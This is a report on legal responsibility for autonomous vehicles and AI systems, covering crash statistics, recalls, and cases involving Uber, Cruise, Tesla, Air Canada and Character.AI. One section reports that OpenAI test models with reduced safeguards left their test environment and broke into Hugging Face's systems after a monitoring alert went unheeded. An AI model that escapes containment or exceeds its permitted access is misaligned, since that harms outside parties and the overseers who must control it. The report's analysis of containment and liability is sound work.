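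*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites earlier studies which found that people hold the human less responsible as automation increases, partly because they think the human has less control. They still hold the human partly responsible at high levels of automation. In another study it cites, people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when a self-driving car caused a crash than when a human driver did.

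A manufacturer's claims about the user's control also seem to matter. Stewart and Gallegos (2025) studied how a manufacturer's advertising would affect whom potential jurors blamed for a self-driving vehicle's collision. In American experiments, most people primarily blamed the driver, but most also put extra blame on the manufacturer if it had claimed that nobody needed to oversee the car.

When users lose control, people shift blame towards the machine and its manufacturer. It is much less clear how the manufacturer's own loss of control affects blame, because these experiments did not vary how well the company could have predicted the mistake. Awad and colleagues asked some participants about the car and others about the company, and the two got similar ratings. Participants apparently did not think the car's decision excused the company, but nobody had told them that the decision was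 unforeseeable.

### Judges and mock jurors

Experts disagree about what these attitudes mean for trials. Awad and colleagues expect juries to be too lenient towards manufacturers when a human and a machine share control and both make mistakes, and suggest that national safety rules may have to compensate for this leniency. Marchant (2020) predicts that jurors will be particularly harsh in cases involving autonomous vehicles and award punitive damages more often. Both could be right, since jurors can easily blame a driver who failed to supervise the car, but can blame only the company when there is no driver.

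In the United States, judges also decide some cases themselves, and legal training doesn't seem to make them neutral about self-driving cars. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022), in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, gave 967 state and federal trial judges descriptions of an accident that involved either a self-driving car or a human driver. Judges who decided fault assigned more responsibility to the self-driving car than to the human driver for an identical accident, and judges who set damages awarded more compensation for an identical injury when the car was self-driving.

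The extra responsibility might be defensible, since a judge could think that a machine with better sensors should have avoided more. The extra compensation is harder to defend, because compensatory damages are supposed to cover the harm, not punish the defendant, and a broken leg costs the same to treat whatever hit it. The experiment therefore suggests that some of the severity comes from dislike of the technology and not from a higher safety standard.

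*Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability*, a South Korean experiment that Cho and colleagues registered in 2025, can test the defence. Its 6,200 participants each judged six accidents, with short animated videos of the collisions. Some of the self-driving cars had an infrared camera that might have prevented the accident at night, and some were better than people at predicting and avoiding collisions. If participants are harsher only on the better-equipped cars, they are judging cars by what the cars could have done. If they are equally harsh on the others, bias is the likelier explanation. For 2,000 of the participants, the researchers replaced the legal terms with everyday language to see whether thinking like a court changes the result.

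### What people expect and what they are entitled to expect

Buiten warns that a legal test based on public expectations could set the wrong standard for new technology. If the public distrusts AI at first, it will expect little, and courts might hold AI products to a lower standard than the products they replace. If people trust AI too much, the standard might be unfairly high. She thinks the test may work well only once people know what they can reasonably expect from such systems.

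The surveys suggest that distrust could raise the safety standard rather than lower it, because "expect" can mean either predict or demand. Someone who predicts that a robot will fall down the stairs can still demand that it doesn't. The Chinese students trusted the self-driving taxi less and were also less willing to accept its risks. A court would therefore raise the standard for a distrusted product if it followed people's demands, but lower it if it followed their predictions. Under the lower standard, a company with a terrible reputation would owe its victims less than a trusted competitor would owe its own.

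The test of what the public expects is usually said to be objective, so a judge doesn't have to find out what people actually think. Buiten saw signs of this approach in the European Commission's draft of the new Directive, which tied expectations more closely to the product's purpose and properties. She also notes that courts have sometimes allowed the public to expect more safety than a product statistically provided, so a manufacturer cannot win just by showing that its record is typical.

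This reply deals with the problem of public mood, but the judge still needs a way to decide how much safety to require. People are not entitled to a car that is five times as safe just because they ask for one. Many who ask for this don't know how many people die on the roads now, and may not have considered the harm that waiting would cause. Informed participants are a better guide, but the British workshops show how much their answers depend on the organisers' explanation. Approval standards, the performance of similar products and the cost of preventing a type of failure give a judge a more reliable basis for the decision.

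Evidence of what people actually expect is most useful when the manufacturer created the expectation. If a company's advertising leads most buyers to believe that they can sleep while the car drives, they are entitled to rely on that, even if the company's engineers knew it was unsafe. The buyers' excessive trust should raise the standard the car has to meet, because the company profited from that trust and could have corrected it. Distrust gives no similar reason to lower the standard, and a pedestrian who never saw the advertising should not get less protection because other people expected the car to be dangerous.

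## Crash records of driverless cars

Waymo publishes the largest crash record for driverless cars. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, about a third of them in Phoenix and most of the rest around San Francisco and Los Angeles. Waymo compares the cars' crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

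| Type of crash | Average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Waymo publishes differences and percentages for the first three rows, and the counts can be calculated from them. With 183 injury crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 79% to 85%, allowing only for chance.

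The figures include crashes that other people caused. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and Waymo's cars had 15. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, from 169 to 88. In most of those, the other driver probably hit the Waymo. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, studied crash reports from all American operators and found that driverless cars ran into the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Abrupt braking by driverless cars could provoke some of these collisions, though Jang found no sign of it.

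The reduction in injury crashes has hardly changed as the mileage has grown. Waymo's researchers found 80% fewer injury crashes in a peer-reviewed study of the first 7.1 million miles. A second peer-reviewed study, of 56.7 million miles, found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer injuries to pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. Waymo's update at 170 million miles reported 82% fewer injury crashes, as did its *From the road* (2026) at 220 million.

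### Building the human benchmark

Raw crash counts would make driverless cars look far worse than they are, because companies report much smaller incidents than human drivers do. Until 2025, the American regulator NHTSA made operators report a scraped undercarriage as a crash. In 41% of the collisions that Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph. Few human drivers would call the police about such a bump. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, and adjusts the figures for human drivers in several ways.

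The company starts with state records of police-reported crashes and miles driven in the counties where it operates. It keeps only the data on passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most.

Adjusting the human benchmark for where a fleet drives can matter a great deal. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A taxi fleet that does 70% of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 4.8 instead. If the fleet has two injury crashes per million miles, its rate is 58% lower than that of human drivers on the same streets, but only 29% lower than the city's average.

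Police records also miss many human crashes. NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo counts every 68 recorded injury crashes as 100. That estimate is national, and reporting may differ between cities, but Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes without the correction.

An injury crash is one in which anyone was hurt, inside or outside the Waymo. For Waymo's cars, even an alleged minor injury counts. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless car that hits someone else's car after 100 miles has the same crash rate as each of those drivers, but would wrongly seem twice as dangerous if compared with the figure of one crash in 200 miles.

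The benchmark still does not adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. Many Waymos also drive empty between trips, so they carry fewer people who could be hurt. Jang found nobody on board in 52% of driverless crashes and calculated that this explains about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between human and driverless crashes.

Empty cars, however, cannot explain most of Waymo's reduction in injuries. In Jang's data, 44% of crashes with people on board caused an injury, compared with 28% of all driverless crashes. If every Waymo had carried someone, its 183 injury crashes might have been about 285, which is still 72% below the figure for human drivers. This adjustment is rough because Jang's data cover other companies and an earlier period. Waymo adds that its airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and it had 95% fewer crashes that opened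 an airbag in its own car.

The benchmark represents the average driver, whereas British law uses the standard of a careful and competent driver. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for attentive, sober drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive. The reduction in crashes is large enough to offset much of this uncertainty. If impaired and distracted people drove a tenth of all miles, they would have to crash about 47 times as often as everyone else for the others to be as safe as Waymo.

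### Insurers and outside researchers

Insurance claims provide a check that does not rely on police records. They also reflect who was responsible, since people claim against the driver or operator they think should pay. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of these claims. In the first, over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the second, over 25.3 million miles, found 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

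The second study also compared Waymo with people driving recent models, which have better safety equipment, and found reductions of 86% and 90%. These figures imply that drivers of recent models had about a fifth fewer injury claims than drivers in general. Some British respondents wanted these drivers as the benchmark because they are harder to beat, but Waymo's lead over them is almost as large as its lead over drivers in general.

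The best outside analysis comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its researchers reviewed reports of 736 crashes from all operators between 2021 and 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

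The second figure is very close to Waymo's own. The first varies widely between cities, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where there were few crashes. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but for injury crashes and over a longer period. Its cars have similar injury rates in Phoenix and San Francisco, at 0.56 and 0.67 per million miles. The human benchmarks differ much more, at 1.95 and 6.71, which explains most of the difference between the two cities' percentages.

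IIHS did its own analysis but had to use Waymo's mileage figures and the operators' crash reports, which may favour the companies that write them. Jang looked at 26 crashes in which the position of the damage indicated that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model that read the operators' descriptions identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven. Serious crashes are hard to hide, because NHTSA requires companies to report them and can investigate, but outsiders have no similar check on mileage.

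### How many miles it takes to count deaths

None of these studies measures deaths separately. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), written when the company had driven 6.1 million miles with trained operators on board, explained that severe crashes are much rarer than minor ones, so it takes many more miles to estimate their rate.

The $3/n$ rule for trials without a failure also applies to miles without a death. If a fleet's death rate is $\lambda$ per mile and deaths occur independently, the probability of having none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. The highest rate that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one at which a death-free record would have had only a 5% chance:

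$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a driverless fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. Each death increases the number of miles needed.

| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show it is as safe as human drivers | Miles needed to show it is twice as safe |
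|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 550 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 870 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 1,155 million |

Even a fleet five times as safe as human drivers would have a 45% chance of failing this test, with at least one death in 275 million miles.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of the lowest figure in the table. At over 4 million miles a week, the company would have passed it in July, but that figure applies only if nobody has died. Waymo does not say how many of its three most serious crashes were fatal, and it accepts that it has not driven enough miles to compare deaths reliably. A national death rate would also be the wrong benchmark for a fleet that drives mostly on city streets. If people cause half as many deaths per mile on those streets as they do nationally, every figure in the table doubles.

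The record establishes a large reduction in serious injuries. With three serious-injury crashes, the true average for that distance could plausibly be as high as nine, which is still about 85% below the human figure of 58. Deaths probably fall too, since speeding, drink and distraction cause many of them. But a system could prevent most ordinary crashes and still have a rare fault that kills people, and 271 million miles is too short a distance to rule that out.

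### One release, 3,067 cars

The formula also assumes that the fleet stays the same, whereas Waymo keeps changing its software. For example, a release from August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software already tried not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After the change, it sometimes calculated that a car waiting behind a school bus was in the way, and as a result drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), lists 3,067 vehicles and estimates that 100% of them had the defect.

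Most of the fleet received the release in mid-September, and Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. Engineers traced the cause in October, and a corrected version reached every car between 5 and 17 November. By then the cars had collected 12 citations but had hit nobody. A human driver who misunderstands the rule about school buses endangers people on one route, and correcting that driver does nothing about the others. Waymo's mistake spread to thousands of cars within weeks, but the company could correct all of them with one update.

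The correction may not have been enough. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles that were still passing stopped school buses. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that most of the incidents happened after the company finished the update. Schools in Austin recorded 19 violations and schools in Atlanta recorded six. According to St-Pierre (2026) in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March.

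A company can restrict its fleet before it has a fix for the software. After a flooding incident in April 2026, Waymo tightened its weather limits the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. All the affected cars had the new limits and updated maps by 20 April, while NHTSA recorded that the permanent remedy was still in development. A manufacturer can impose such restrictions without knowing why the software failed, even when it has little control over the system's behaviour.

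### The freeway ban

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven more entered closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had failed to recognise the zones, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The company restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began to resume freeway trips on 25 June.

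The problem came back, with eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to the recall documents that Rivers describes. Another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling their driving there "an imminent hazard to public safety". In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson points out that the latest incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed earlier incidents in May. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The company then paused freeway driving everywhere else. It had allowed freeway driving in only five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar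 Prieto, 2026).

On 19 November Waymo filed the two recalls that covered its whole fleet. A collision revealed the fault with police hand signals. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company had completed the update for this fault on 6 November, almost two weeks before filing the recall.

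According to Rivers, Waymo stresses that the closed-lane incidents involved no injuries or collisions. That is weak evidence of safety. Even if the 11 incidents were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 24% of such incidents end in a collision. They were not independent, since several cars made the same mistake in the same place.

The ban is compatible with the 82% reduction in injury crashes, because a car that drives through a construction zone without hitting anyone does not add to the crash count, and Waymo's human benchmark excludes freeways. The department had evidence of a specific, repeated failure around road workers, and Waymo had published no freeway record to weigh against it. To compare crash rates, the department would have had to wait for enough crashes, and workers would have been hit in the meantime.

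A bad software update also shows up slowly in a long record. If an update tripled the rate of injury crashes for eight weeks, while the fleet drove 32 million miles, it would cause about 43 extra crashes, but Waymo's overall reduction would fall only from 82% to 78%. The company could notice much sooner by counting injury crashes each week, because it would see about eight instead of the usual two or three. Weekly counts would not work for serious-injury crashes. At the present rate, the fleet has about one every five months, so even a threefold increase could go unnoticed for a long time.

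### How far the results carry over

A manufacturer can make cars that are much safer than the average driver on city streets without being able to predict their individual decisions. Nobody at Waymo could have listed the 183 injury crashes in advance, but the rate has stayed close to the same level through years of new software. The fleet easily meets Geistfeld's proposed test of being twice as safe as conventional vehicles, at least for injuries. It is between five and six times as safe on injury crashes, so it would not meet the ten-times standard of Families for Safe Streets for those, but it would for serious ones. A regulator that requires only average human safety is setting a lower standard than one company already meets.

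Waymo says its crash data do not settle whether its cars are "safe enough". It makes that decision before each release, using its safety case. The crash data come too late for the decision and describe earlier versions of the software.

They also describe only one company. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Waymo's early driverless cars in San Francisco crashed less often per mile than human-driven ride-hailing cars, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often. Each company had driven only about a million miles or less, and the comparison included minor crashes. Other operators do not publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for them.

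This gap can be hard to see in the federal data. Waymo enters "none" as the driver in its reports, whereas Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a researcher who selected only reports that listed no driver would get 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company, and might present the result as a finding about driverless cars in general.

Waymo also chooses where it drives, and none of its established cities gets much snow. It runs every car itself, with help from remote staff. A company that sold the same software to private owners in Minnesota would lose several of these advantages, so it could not assume it would match Waymo's crash rate.

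A newcomer could, however, test its own injury rate fairly quickly. If human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, as in Waymo's benchmark, and the new fleet is as safe as Waymo's, about 3 million miles would almost always be enough to show that its injury crash rate is lower than the average driver's. Regulators could require that evidence, along with the mileage behind it, before allowing a company to expand, and again when it moves onto freeways or into snow.

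## Court cases and incidents in which control was disputed

When an autonomous system hurts someone, the company behind it usually says that somebody else was in control, such as a safety driver, the car's owner or the customer who gave the instructions. Few of these disputes reach a judgment, so accident investigators and regulators provide much of the evidence.

### Uber's test car and its operator

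On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself along a set route at 45 mph. An employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat to take over if something went wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 370 feet away. It classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, but never as a pedestrian, and it failed to predict her path. It determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid her, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber relied on the operator,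 Vasquez, to do that. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber could not have predicted that sequence of wrong labels, but it had made other decisions that mattered. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking during self-driving tests without fully replacing them. It had also stopped sending a second operator in each car. A camera recorded the operators, but the company rarely checked the recordings.

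The type of failure was foreseeable too. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*, Uber's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The city plainly expected some people to cross there, because it had put up four signs on that stretch of the median telling them not to.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators as contributing factors, along with Arizona's lax oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The agency also called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. If the lapse was typical, Uber should have planned for it, so it is a little odd that the agency ranked Uber's failings below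 the operator's.

No court decided how to divide responsibility between Uber and Vasquez, the car's operator. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, and prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. They charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's term "moral crumple zone", for a person blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over, only partly describes her position, because an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or at least slow the car.

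The investigators' findings would not have settled a civil case either, because the NTSB does not assign blame and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. A family that sued would have to prove the same facts again with its own experts.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and let Volvo's emergency braking work during tests. It could have done all of this before Herzberg died. Although the software made the first mistake, the case against Uber rests mainly on how it had arranged for people to catch such mistakes.

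### Cruise and the second movement

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of an autonomous taxi with no safety driver, run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard but hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise could fairly say that another driver had started the accident and that its car had very little time to react. Neither point excused the car for moving again after the collision. The software mistook the collision for a side impact, and engineers had programmed it to move the car out of traffic after a side impact. An attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have checked before driving on. Cruise later recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded after a crash.

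California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the collision, mainly because, it said, the cars were unsafe for public use and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Officials said the company had not shown them the dragging, while Cruise insisted that it had played them the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that staff had tried to show the video over a poor connection and had not told officials about the dragging because they expected officials to see it in the video.

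In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator over incomplete crash reports. It paid another $500,000 to resolve a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. It also settled with the injured woman. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

No court therefore ruled on whether the pull-over manoeuvre was a defect, though it would be hard to defend under most of the tests in earlier sections. The manoeuvre was enough to justify a recall, but the company's conduct afterwards probably did more to end its operations, because a regulator can't keep relying on a manufacturer to monitor its own fleet once it stops believing the reports. A company fully controls what it tells a regulator, even when it can't predict what its cars will do.

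### Tesla's Autopilot and a dropped phone

In Benavides v. Tesla, by contrast, the car's owner was at the wheel and was supposed to supervise Autopilot. In April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that he dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. The car hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

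Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, caused the crash, not the design of the car, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. This defence had a strong factual basis, because McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed, and he admitted that he was not looking.

Tesla could be held liable even if McGee was also at fault. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had done too little to keep them attentive, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. In August 2025 the jury found the design defective and the warnings inadequate. It assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had settled separately.

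| Part of the award | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tesla's share of the compensation for Benavides' estate | $19.5 million |
| Tesla's share of the compensation for Angulo | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | $200 million |
| Total Tesla owes | $242.6 million |

The jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million, so the finding against McGee saved Tesla about $86 million in compensation. Under the EU's 2024 Directive, his carelessness would not have reduced what Tesla owed the victims. But punitive damages, which are meant to punish the company's conduct, make up more than four-fifths of the total award against Tesla. Most of the money therefore depends much more on how the jury saw Tesla's behaviour than on what the software did at the intersection.

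Tesla turned down a $60 million settlement. It also objected to the use at trial of Elon Musk's public claims about Autopilot, but the judge rejected the objection, according to Electrek (2026). Using the claims was reasonable because a company that tells buyers its car can nearly drive itself influences how closely they watch the road, which weakens its case for blaming them when they look away.

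In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the evidence more than supported it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, and several groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending and describes the Chamber's objection to a duty to fit features that are not standard in the car industry. That objection has some force in a negligence case, where courts look at what other companies do, but less in a design-defect case, because a whole industry can leave out a cheap safety feature.

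Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the judgment or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. If the court multiplied only Tesla's share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $128 million. If it multiplied the whole $129 million, the limit would be $387 million and the award would not change. WLF, another group supporting Tesla, argues in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

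Federal investigators found that a Tesla driver in Texas "overrode" Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down before the car crashed into a house and killed a 76-year-old woman, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. That finding establishes who was controlling the speed, but as Benavides shows, a jury may still ask whether the manufacturer should have expected drivers to do such things and designed the car accordingly. The jury may also decide that no sensible design would have helped. Tesla won two earlier Autopilot trials in California in 2023.

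### A chatbot that gave the wrong advice

The purest version of the plea came in a small-claims case about an airline ticket. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong. The chatbot's answer linked to another page of the site, which stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Air Canada refused to pay, and Moffatt took it to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

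Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". In its 2024 decision, it held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another. It awarded the customer, Moffatt, about C$812, including interest and fees.

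The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a careless false statement that someone reasonably relies on. It did not need to decide whether the airline could have predicted the chatbot's particular answer. Air Canada knew its own fare policy and had chosen to let a chatbot explain it to customers. The company gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was, so the decision is of little help in predicting how a tribunal would treat a company that can prove it tested its system thoroughly.

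This tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and a larger case would have had more evidence and better arguments. Even so, the tribunal's reasoning would be hard to refute. If an employee had given the same advice at a ticket desk, the airline would have had to pay, and customers have no reason to trust its website less than its staff. California's AB 316 now bars companies from using an argument similar to the airline's as a defence.

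### Is a chatbot a product?

In Garcia v. Character Technologies, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. He was 14 when he took his own life in February 2024, after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app for talking to AI companions. Garcia blamed the app's design. The defendants were the app's developer, two of its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company.

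Control was unusually divided. Character Technologies had trained the language model and built the app, users created many of the characters, and Setzer's messages influenced the replies. The company could not have foreseen each reply, but it decided who could use the app, how human the characters seemed and what would happen when a child spent hours talking to them.

The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the replies were speech protected by the US Constitution and that the app was a service rather than a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to continue. She declined at that stage to hold that the replies were protected speech. She also held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app itself, such as the lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

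That distinction helps a plaintiff, just as judging a car by its design does. Garcia would not have had to prove that the company chose or foresaw a particular sentence, only that a safer app was possible and would have prevented the harm. But the distinction will often be hard to apply. If a chatbot encourages a child to keep a secret from a parent, the sentence expresses an idea, but the chatbot's tendency to produce such sentences comes from its training.

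The families' lawsuits against Character Technologies and Google ended in an agreement to settle, announced in January 2026, so Garcia never had to prove a defect. The ruling shows that a court may treat a chatbot as a product when deciding whether a case can continue, but not how safe such a product has to be.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents caused harm before any customer had bought them. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into its systems, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reported that the models had left the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities.

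OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach included both its own decisions and model behaviour it had not wanted. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company said it had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards for the test and called the incident "unprecedented". Underhill's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face* (2026) explains that a later technical report attributed most of the activity to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

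CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged the activity of OpenAI's agents on 27 June, but the run was allowed to continue. OpenAI intervened on 4 July, after one of its internal services failed, and resumed its evaluations three days later. The agents then attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI may not have been able to predict where the agents would go, but after the first alert it had reason to know that they were not staying within their intended limits.

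Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. When OpenAI came forward, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent matters in criminal law, since hacking offences generally require a person who meant to get in without permission, but it matters much less in deciding who should pay for the repairs.

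Product liability law fits this kind of harm poorly. The 2024 Directive exempts products that are not yet on the market or in service, and the usual tests of a defect make little sense here. The public has no particular expectations of a research model it has never heard of, and a court cannot easily ask for a safer design when the test was meant to show how dangerous the model could be without its safeguards.

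The company should be judged mainly on whether it contained the test. The NTSB reasoned that because Uber's driving system was still in development and everyone expected it to fail sometimes, safety depended on the precautions around it. For a car, those are attentive operators and working brakes. The developer of an AI agent may have little control over what the model will do, but it can still largely control what the model can reach. Its precautions include isolation from the internet, alarms, and someone with the authority to stop the run when an alarm sounds.

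Negligence law can deal with this, but the injured company would have to show that the precautions fell short of reasonable care, and there may be no settled practice to compare them with. An older rule of strict liability may suit such tests better. Since the nineteenth century, English courts have applied it in some cases when something dangerous that people keep on their land escapes and does damage, and American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting. A company that removes a model's safeguards to test its hacking skills creates a similar risk for its own purposes, and others on the internet can do little about it.

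Strict liability would mainly encourage developers to spend more on containment. One objection is that it would discourage tests that reveal dangers before release. It would make careless tests more expensive, but a company that skipped the tests would face larger claims later, when customers were using the same model, provided that the law held it liable for those as well.

### Banks and their customers' agents

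On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said the bank was blocking outside AI agents from customers' accounts because they were too risky (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*). Banks have also begun to address the risk by contract, and the following month several warned customers that they could be liable for an agent's mistakes. *Wells Fargo Tells Customers They Are Responsible for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes one bank's new terms, and *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable* (Hindustan Times, 2026) names three more banks.

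Under JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use*, anyone who uses an AI agent, or allows one to be used, is responsible if it misinterprets their instructions, does something unintended or exceeds the authority they gave it. The agent must also identify itself as an AI, and the bank may block it at any time.

A bank can argue more convincingly than Air Canada that it did not control the software, because it neither chose nor built the customer's agent. The customer chose the agent but does not control how it interprets instructions. The company that developed the agent is best placed to prevent such mistakes, but the bank's terms do not cover what that company owes the customer. That depends on the customer's contract with the developer and on liability law, which often excludes purely financial losses.

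Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a cheap television, and it buys one for $3,000 that the customer didn't want. If the law treats the payment as authorised, the customer loses the $3,000 unless the shop takes the television back. If the payment was unauthorised, US rules on electronic payments usually limit the customer's loss to $50, as long as the customer reports it promptly, and the bank bears most of the rest.

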